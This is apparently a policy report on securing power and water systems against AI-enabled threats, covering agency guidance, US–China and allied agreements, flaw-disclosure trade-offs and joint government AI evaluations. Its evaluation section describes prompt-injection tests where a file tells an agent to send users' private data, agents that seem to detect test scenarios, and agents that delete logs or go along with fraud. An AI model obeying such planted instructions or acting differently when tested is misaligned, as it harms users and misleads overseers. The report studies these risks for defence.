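Agents add risks because they can act. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent assigned to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, a company gives an agent wide access to install updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the record of who has been on the network. The agencies also worry about agents that trust one another too readily, and about chains of decisions so long that nobody can tell which step caused an error.

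They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, giving each one as little access as possible, and expanding its freedom in stages. People should approve high-stakes actions, and the operator should be able to return the system to an earlier, reliable version. For plants, their guidance refers readers back to the December principles.

In October 2026, the United States went further alone when NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

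Fewer countries have signed the advice as it has become more specific. A small group of close intelligence partners can presumably agree on a text faster, and anyone may read and use the result. But no national agency from Chile or Nigeria, whose utilities buy much of the same equipment, helped decide what a plant could reasonably do.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies addressed company boards and executives in *The AI shift in cyber risk*. CISA and the NSA signed for the United States, and one agency signed for each of the other four countries. The agency heads expected frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to exceed industry expectations and transform both attack and defence. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

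The agencies told leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install security fixes faster, deal with equipment that its maker no longer supports, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that these actions "are not new".

The three-page statement gives no data or cases to support its timeline, so readers have to rely on the agencies' judgement. Events soon supported its advice, though not necessarily its forecast. The attacks on water utilities that began the following month succeeded mostly because operators had left controllers open to the internet, and in Monterrey a password had been enough to stop an attacker using AI. In late November, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) again advised reducing exposure and fixing flaws promptly, because the automated tools then in use made attacks faster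 and more numerous but relied on the same methods and exploited the same weaknesses.

Installing fixes faster is difficult for a plant that cannot easily stop its pumps, and a badly tested update can cause an outage. The agencies recognised that operational systems have long update cycles. They advised setting priorities but did not explain how to choose between leaving a known flaw in place and installing a risky update. For many plants, the best option is to isolate the old controller, which makes the update much less urgent.

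In June the agencies urged defenders to use AI to find flaws, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. This advice is also in some tension with their May guide to AI agents, which recommended keeping agents to low-risk tasks. An operator can follow both if AI raises the alarm and a person decides whether to disconnect a pump station, but the two conflict if attacks become too fast for a person to respond in time. Neither document covers what a plant should do then.

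### How voluntary advice takes effect

The agencies say the December principles are entirely voluntary. Some laws, such as the EU AI Act, impose duties, but joint guidance has to influence operators in other ways.

Purchasing is the most direct route. Once a utility puts one of the recommended terms into a contract, the supplier has a legal duty to that utility to meet it. Governments are large customers too. In October 2026 the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, urged CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology (OT) in federal buildings. Such a directive wouldn't bind private or local operators, but the coalition argued that it would send them "a strong demand signal" about good practice (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). A supplier that changed a product for federal agencies might well sell the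 same version to utilities.

An insurer can ask about the same safeguards before it sells a policy, and can charge more if the answers are poor. Claroty (2026), which sells security for industrial systems, lists meeting cyber insurers' requirements as one reason to protect such systems. It is unclear whether many insurers ask about AI models in particular.

Regulators can also use the advice without passing a new rule. U.S. power companies must already show auditors that they meet mandatory grid-reliability standards. NAES, a power plant services company, recommends that companies using AI in compliance reviews or testing record which data the tool examined, what it produced and who checked the result. It describes these records as evidence under existing rules rather than a separate AI standard. A power company that cannot explain what its AI did may therefore have trouble with an auditor,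 even though no rule mentions AI.

### Have operators taken it up?

The principles appear to have reached the industry. For instance, Wills at NAES explained them to plant operators in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. Evidence that operators have changed what they do is much harder to find.

*Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks and BlastWave, 2026) summarises a Takepoint Research survey, published in July 2026, on the use of AI to protect industrial systems. Nearly 88% of respondents were using, testing, considering or planning such AI, but 5.0% had agents in full operation. Only 11.9% had drawn up and checked a formal list of the AI decisions that could directly affect equipment, safety or the continuity of service. A little over a third had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because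 they had tested them.

Both of the survey's sponsors sell industrial security, so they benefit from results that make customers look unprepared. The findings they announced also don't show whether respondents had read the principles, or what they were doing before December 2025. Few operators have handed real work to AI agents, which is what the agencies would want, but cost and ordinary caution could explain that as well as the principles could. The 11.9% is more worrying, because an operator that hasn't identified which AI decisions affect the plant can't know where it needs human approval.

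The SANS survey results are also hard to interpret. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) says that a third of organisations with industrial systems reported an incident in 2026, and that SANS recorded its largest single-year jump. Attacks might have done more harm without the guidance, so these figures don't show that it failed.

The previous year's SANS Institute survey gives some support to binding rules. It found that regulated sites had incidents about as often as others but suffered almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulation may well limit the damage once an attacker gets in. Regulated sites may also be larger and richer, which would explain part of the difference.

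A requirement can be as ineffective as advice if it isn't enforced. The White House required federal agencies to list their connected industrial and building equipment by September 2024. Government auditors later found that only 7 of the 22 civilian agencies they reviewed had fully complied, as Greig reported. OTCC used this finding to argue that guidance alone had not worked. But the lists were mandatory, so the case is better evidence for enforcement than for adding another rule.

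### Can a small utility do any of this?

Critics of security requirements often point out that the operators who most need protection can least afford it. The United States has about 150,000 drinking water and wastewater providers, most of them small, with few staff and tight budgets (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). In the summer attacks, hackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well in Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people. Officials restored the system hours later and asked residents to save water in the meantime. A utility of that size is unlikely to have the security chief, AI specialist and spare set of controllers for testing that appear in the December principles.

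An earlier attempt to impose basic security checks on water systems shows how strong this objection can be. On 3 March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states that existing rules required them to examine the cybersecurity of a water system's OT during its regular sanitary survey, an inspection of the whole system. The requirement did not concern AI. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri challenged it in court in April, arguing, according to JD Supra, that the EPA had in effect made a new rule without the required public notice. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association joined the challenge.

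The industry also disputed whether the inspections would work. NACWA, an association of clean water agencies, said in *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) that it had warned they would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states. AWWA (2023) said sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job" but called for strong security measures of another kind.

A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, gave the litigation as the reason and encouraged states to carry out the reviews voluntarily. The episode shows that a government can lose even a modest rule if it gives the people who must carry it out too little say or too little money. It does not prove that small utilities could not have met the requirement, because the EPA withdrew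 it before the court ruled on the merits.

A small utility can skip most of the December principles by not adding AI. The agencies prefer an established tool where one will do, and a town with a simple pumping station probably gains little from a model. The utility still has to ask suppliers about any AI in new equipment and how to turn it off. Defending against attackers who use AI is a separate task, but the most useful steps, such as taking controllers off the internet and changing their default passwords, need no AI expertise.

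Even cheap steps require expertise, and other organisations have to provide some of it. The Water Watch Center, which started in August 2026, pays security firms to give rural utilities free monitoring and advice. By November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). It is a joint project of the National Rural Water Association, which had fought the 2023 requirement, and the volunteer hackers' group DEF CON Franklin. The association's role in the project makes its earlier objection look more like a dispute about method than indifference to security.

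The centre is still very small compared with the need. Teale reported in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026) that just over 100 systems had contacted it by late November. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the country's water and wastewater providers, although some of the others are large enough not to need it. The smallest systems also miss out on some public money. One EPA grant programme awarded $11.75 million for cybersecurity and protection from extreme weather, but only to midsize and large drinking water systems.

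Congress has not settled whether to start with rules or resources. Willson reported that in August two Democratic senators proposed letting the EPA require utilities to fix weaknesses it finds. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the responsible committee, called for more resources. *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) describes a rival House bill that would certify a standards body led by the water sector, modelled on the one for electricity. The senators' bill would make security evaluations compulsory only for large utilities, so a city the size of Braham would probably still have to ask for help before anyone checked its controllers.

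## What can two governments agree that a larger group cannot?

Two governments can exchange secrets that neither would give to a larger group, because each has to trust only one partner. Close allies do this routinely. But the technology agreements that the United States made with Britain, Japan and India in 2025 and 2026 deal far more with building and selling AI than with keeping it from disrupting power or water supplies. The United States and China, which trust each other much less, had agreed by December 2026 to hold talks on AI and to alert each other to serious incidents. Neither had publicly explained how the alerts would work.

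### What pairs of governments exchange

Joint guidance is public, so the agencies that write it leave out anything an attacker could use. A classified threat report can be much more specific. Suppose British intelligence intercepts a message showing that a criminal group has the passwords for one make of pump controller in Texas. It can name the group and the controller to its American counterpart, which can then warn the utilities without revealing the source. By long-standing practice, the Americans may not pass the report to a third country unless the British agree.

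Intelligence agencies follow this practice because every extra recipient might leak the secret. If each partner had a 2% chance of leaking a given secret, a state that told one partner would run a 2% risk. If it told all 17 other countries behind the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development, the chance of at least one leak would be about 29%, assuming leaks were independent.

Allies also lend each other staff. An engineer on loan to a partner's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models) can learn things that reports seldom include, such as which results the testers distrust. The institutes can share test methods they don't publish, because a developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to pass them, and because a test of whether a model can attack a programmable logic controller (PLC) is partly a guide to attacking one. A government can also warn its partner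 of a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, which gives the partner time to disconnect its most exposed equipment.

Secrecy limits who benefits, though, since a private warning to London does not help a utility in Nairobi that runs the same controller. Sharing between two governments is most useful while a flaw has no fix and few people know about it, but once a fix exists, the priority is to tell everyone.

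### What the allied agreements contain

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed an unusually practical memorandum between their countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes were to develop common ways of testing models, run at least one joint test, explore staff exchanges and share information about models' capabilities and risks. That year they jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. There is much less public evidence of staff exchanges or private warnings, but governments have good reasons to keep warnings confidential.

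In 2025 both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The later agreements show a similar change of emphasis.

| Agreement | Main commitment on safety or infrastructure | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK institute memorandum, April 2024 | Common test methods, a joint test, shared information on risks | Joint tests of two models in 2024 |
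| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Institutes to work on measurement and standards, study advanced models and exchange staff | Washington suspended the deal in December 2025 |
| US–Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Similar work between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute | No joint work on protecting infrastructure has come to light |
| US–India AI Opportunity Partnership, 2026 | Light regulation and digital infrastructure | No joint work on protecting infrastructure has come to light |

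The British deal also covered nuclear energy and quantum computing, and its sections on AI dealt largely with research, exports and data centres. It was to take effect alongside progress on a separate trade deal. Washington suspended the technology deal less than three months after the signing, when trade talks stalled over matters such as Britain's digital services tax and food standards. The institutes had worked together before the deal, so their work may have continued. Still, it was a poor idea to put safety work in a deal that Washington could suspend over a dispute about food standards.

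Japan also made a separate agreement with the United States. *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council (Scott and Pan, 2026), describes that agreement as partly about critical materials for AI, and the Indian partnership as focused on "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure. In these documents, "infrastructure" usually means planned data centres. In February 2025, for example, President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised a plan to finance, power and connect large American AI installations in India. Such installations may need a lot of electricity, but a plan to build them does not protect the grid that supplies it.

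None of these agreements is a treaty, and they show only part of what allies do. The United States and Britain have exchanged intelligence under a secret agreement since 1946, and would probably use it to warn each other of an attack on a water system. Japan and India have no long-standing arrangement on that scale, so an explicit promise to share warnings about infrastructure would have helped them more. Unfortunately, the agreements contain little on the subject.

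Some allies also doubt that they can rely on the United States. Scott and Pan report fears that Washington could shut off AI systems abroad to force a diplomatic concession. They recommend a system for the United States and its partners to share information about AI risks and vulnerabilities in real time. They also want the United States and Britain to give other countries the results of their model evaluations. These results would help countries with no testing institute, but the two governments would have to decide which were safe to release more widely.

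### The United States and China, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, instead attributes the talks' difficulties to different views of the threat, different policies and the change of administration in Washington. Both accounts could be true, but choosing better delegates would solve only the problem that MacCarthy and Schonander describe.

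The two countries did reach one understanding in November of that year, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and the leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it.

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. In May, following a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping such models from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", which may consist only of meetings, without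 the agreed procedures that a protocol would normally contain.

On 20 September, after talks in New York with Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Keeping chips off the agenda was sensible, but using the trade talks as the venue makes it easier for tariffs and chips to return to the discussion.

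Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced a formal agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The passages on AI did not mention non-state actors, and no protocol of the kind Bessent described in May is publicly known.

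On 10 November Bessent expanded on the American aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

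Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His wording left the scope of the agreement unclear, because a single sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) referred both to "any military decisions" and to AI not acting alone in "major military actions". An automated attack on a power company's network might break the first rule but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

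No account of a separate November session of the AI dialogue had appeared by early December, though the leaders' meeting may have been meant to serve as that session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen meeting also showed why two governments can sometimes agree when a larger group can't. Trump opposed global regulation of AI there, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Trump had accepted a channel with China in September. A bilateral channel is easier to accept because it gives no other country a vote on American policy and either side can abandon it more easily.

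### Should they share assessments before negotiating limits?

Some ideas in these talks resemble proposals from an unofficial dialogue that Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run since October 2019. In Brookings' collection of essays by participants, Kyle Chan proposes that the two governments agree on basic safety guidelines for models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise a criminal could use whichever country's models had the weaker limits.

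Chan also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, such as what they asked a model to do and how they behaved. His third proposal is an emergency line. If a terrorist group attacked an American power company and disguised the attack as Chinese, officials could use the line to determine who was responsible before either government retaliated.

The first two proposals work better for models that a company runs on its own computers than for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its limits, and the developer has no record of how people use it after that. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open, and they expect China to treat any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest that the two countries study how to make open models safer, which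 they call an unsolved technical problem. Bessent's aim in May of keeping advanced models from non-state actors would therefore be very hard to achieve through company safeguards alone.

The Chinese contributors to the collection broadly support Chan but add conditions. Qi Haotian recommends starting with small projects on specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions into infrastructure, and building trust through repeated contact. He also warns that broad restrictions could keep useful technology from poorer countries. Zheng thinks two countries are not enough, because attackers can move to the least regulated system anywhere. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a few "red lines" and then take them to the United Nations.

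MacCarthy and Schonander would start with less than that. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce a short list of risks, with no concessions from either side. They argue that limits require some trust, which the two governments don't yet have, but that each already has its own reasons to test models well. For example, China can check whether a model gives dangerous advice to a power station without first getting a promise from the United States.

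Rival governments may find it easiest to begin by sharing reports of defective AI code and mistaken AI recommendations that could cause catastrophic harm to infrastructure. A report that a chlorine-dosing model failed during a flood would help the other country's engineers and be of fairly little use to an attacker. A report on how a model broke into a programmable logic controller would help both engineers and attackers.

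Governments also partly agree on what to discuss. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, finds the same concerns recurring in national policies, including cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Similar concerns do not guarantee similar policies. Two governments can both fear AI-enabled attacks on power grids while each plans for its own forces to carry out such attacks.

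Other analysts want more ambitious talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who describe both positions, think these goals are too ambitious for now.

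Whether two governments should share testing methods or agree on limits depends on what is causing the danger. If developers release unsafe models because they don't know how to test them, sharing methods could help a great deal, even without any promises. If they know the risks and release the models anyway to stay ahead of a rival, better tests won't stop them, and some mutual limit may be necessary. Both problems probably exist. Sharing assessments first still seems better, since negotiators could hardly write a limit on dangerous capabilities without a common way to measure them. But it would be a mistake to treat sharing as a substitute for limits, and governments could easily spend years in technical meetings without negotiating any.

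### Illustration: whether to disclose a flaw

Suppose an American intelligence agency discovers a flaw in a PLC that both American and Chinese water plants use. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to get into Chinese systems. If it tells the manufacturer, plants in both countries can install a fix, and the agency loses that access.

Let p be the chance that someone else finds the flaw, L the loss to the United States if they do, and v the intelligence value of keeping it secret. Assume for now that disclosure would prevent the whole loss. The United States then gains by disclosing when p × L is greater than v. The table uses L = 100 and v = 10, in any common unit.

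| Situation | Expected loss that disclosure prevents | Value of secrecy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% | 5 | 10 | Keep the secret |
| p = 30% | 30 | 10 | Disclose |
| p = 30%, but the fix prevents only 30% of the loss | 9 | 10 | Keep the secret |

The choice changes when p passes 10%. AI could raise p above that threshold by letting many more people search the same software for flaws. It may also reduce v, because a secret way into Chinese plants is worthless once China finds and fixes the flaw.

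Nobody has published a reliable value of p for industrial controllers in 2026. Two studies from 2017, well before current AI models, give an idea of the uncertainty. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined flaws mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that someone else also found 15% to 20% of them within a year. With the numbers in this example, secrecy is the better choice under the RAND estimate and disclosure is better under the other.

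The last row of the table matters for plants that can't easily stop their pumps. If few of them install the fix, disclosure prevents less harm and may help attackers by showing them where to look. So a government that helps its utilities fix or isolate old controllers also gives its intelligence agency a stronger reason to disclose flaws.

Something similar has already happened with office software. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. After someone stole the agency's tool, Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. In May, attackers whom the United States and Britain later identified as North Korean used the flaw to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals and Chinese petrol stations, among many other victims. The NSA had probably underestimated p, and many victims had not installed the fix, which had been available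 for two months.

In this example, the United States doesn't need a Chinese promise in return. Disclosure is worthwhile whenever it prevents enough harm at home, and Chinese plants benefit as a side effect. This supports acting in parallel, at least for flaws in shared equipment. An agreement could still help by making each side more likely to hear about flaws the other finds.

### Spying, verification and intruders already inside

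Exchanging information with a rival can help its spies. A list of suspicious users can reveal how a government watches them, and test methods can show attackers what works. Reporting a flaw to a manufacturer may also inform its government. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. A government can reduce the risk by sharing its conclusions but not its methods, or by waiting until a fix is ready. These limits rule out most of what Britain and the United States exchange, but they still allow warnings about failed models, known criminals and flaws that a manufacturer can repair quickly.

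Verification is harder because, as Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, observes, computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors count traditional weapons. Neither government could prove that the other had reported every serious incident or disclosed every flaw, but each can check some of the reports it receives. If China reports a flaw in a Siemens controller, American engineers can test the controller themselves.

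An agreement without inspections may also have some effect, if only for a few years. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported the next year that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun before the agreement, which may therefore explain only part of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

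The most serious objection is that each country accuses the other of having already broken into essential systems. In February 2024 US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had been inside some of them for at least five years, and the agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies this. In October 2025 it accused the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time, on which finance, power and communications depend.

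A government with hidden access to a rival's water plants has a strong reason not to help repair them. In the example, this access would raise v, and if v were 40 instead of 10, even a 30% chance of discovery would not justify disclosure. Zheng replies that both countries still have an interest in stopping third parties, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists need not limit either state's own AI. This is a fair answer for threat reports about a criminal group, but a much weaker one for flaws, because a fix that keeps criminals out also keeps out the government's own spies.

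However, the intrusions strengthen the case for an emergency line. If a power company knows that Chinese hackers have been in its network and its controllers suddenly fail, officials will naturally suspect China, even if a criminal or a faulty AI update caused the failure. The unsolved attacks on water utilities in July showed how long such doubts can last. American officials would be right to check any Chinese denial made over the new channel, but China might also be able to supply evidence they could test, such as records from a server the attackers had used.

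## How do governments test AI models together?

Governments test AI models together mainly by dividing up the work. Their institutes agree on a set of tasks, a few institutes run the models, and the others translate the tasks and check the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) published three such exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes learned a lot about how tests go wrong, but the exercises provide little evidence about whether a model could damage a power station or a water plant.

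### Why two institutes get different scores

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to a model, with a rule for scoring what it does. The score depends on the set-up as well as the model. If testers in London let a model run its own programs during a hacking test and testers in Tokyo do not, the London testers will probably rate the same model as more dangerous. The wording of the instructions (the prompt) and the language used can have a similar effect.

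The number of attempts matters more than most readers expect. Suppose a model taking a 100-task test always solves 30 tasks, never solves another 30, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any attempt.

| How the institute scores the test | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 38% |
| One attempt, with a judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures | 44% |
| Success in any of ten attempts | 66% |

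The 66% figure matters most to a government worried about attackers, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, while the 38% is the relevant figure for a utility that wants to rely on the model.

The lenient judge in the table is a common problem. When a computer cannot check an answer against a key, testers often have a second language model grade it, and that model makes mistakes too.

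Some causes are harder to spot. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's guide for evaluators, warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. A model may also find the answers online, or behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

### The Network and its members

The American institute founded the Network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although members can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission.

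The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its members met in San Diego in December 2025. There they dropped "safety" from the name, focused the Network on the science of measurement and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The United States wants this work to produce technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These aims make Chinese membership unlikely, but they give an administration that dislikes global regulation a reason to stay in the network.

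### The first two exercises

The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a pilot joint test in October and November 2024. They gave Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, three public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that two of the tests were probably too easy to be informative. It used them anyway because the aim was to learn how to run a test jointly. On the third test, which covered fourteen languages, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

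The second exercise, which the institutes presented in Paris in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Singapore ran the main tests in ten languages. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. An institute that relied on the judge alone could have misjudged how safe the model was in either language.

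### The third exercise: fraud and leaked information

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part. The United States did not, although it attended the Network's meeting that month and the testers used some American code. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nobody could lose real money. The report does not name the models, but Model A was a larger closed model and Model B a smaller open-weight one.

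In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A few requests were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password. An agent passed the first kind of task by refusing, the second by ignoring the hidden instruction, and the tweet task by leaving out the password or asking what to do.

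Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe to talk to may be much less safe once it can act.

The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. An agent could also fail an innocent task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in one of these ways. Model B's 77% failure rate therefore does not mean that it did harm in all of those cases.

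The Canadian team found that when the agents went along with a harmful request, they often finished the job in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they could not operate the translated tools. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

The scores are also imprecise. Singapore ran each combination of model and language once, and with 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Most of the differences between languages are too small to be meaningful. Even Model A's English score varies between chapters, from 57% in the Farsi chapter to 60% in the French one.

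Two other models graded the agents' work, and people in the participating institutes checked the grades. The two grading models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. In one case, they classed a task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, concluded that such models can't yet reliably replace people as graders.

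People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some agents seemed to detect that the scenarios were not real. One agreed to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, describing this as an exercise with a fictional character, so it is hard to know what it would have done with a real form.

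### The third exercise: hacking puzzles

Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They used two open-weight models, E and F, and two public collections of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a prepared computer or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. Intercode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level ones. The models made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the testers then varied the settings to see which affected the results.

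In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts at the Intercode puzzles but only 10.5% at the Cybench ones. Model F's success rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of puzzles affected the result far more than any setting the testers changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), made almost no difference. When the testers removed one of the models' tools, the models usually did the same thing with another.

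Perhaps the most useful result came from repeating the attempts. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts but not others, and Model F did the same with 45. If two institutes had each tried every puzzle once, they might have disagreed on as many as a quarter of the puzzles without either making a mistake.

The tests also had many faults. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures out of ten. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A more capable model might have found a way round such faults. They may have made these two models look weaker than they were, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making them look stronger.

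Seah and colleagues found in their analysis that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The report's key findings swap the two models, and UK AISI repeated the error in its summary. The mistake is small, but testers who relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this exercise, so its scores are a poor guide to what AI could do in December 2026, though its lessons about method have lasted better. By May 2026, a frontier model was already taking over a whole simulated company network in Britain's own tests. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues wrote that they had found no public record of a later joint exercise.

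### What the institutes agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities, what to test first when money is short, or how to test a complete AI system rather than just the model inside it.

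The Network's guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It covers automated tests of language models, and much of its advice deals with problems that the exercises had exposed. For example:

- Testers should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and keep a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score.
- They should compare an automated judge's grades with people's on a representative sample.
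- They should record the model's version, its host and every setting, and keep full logs.
- If a score differs a lot from the developer's own, they should check whether they have tested a weakened copy.

This advice is sensible, and a new testing body could use it straight away. But the guide leaves out the tests that matter most for attacks on infrastructure: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

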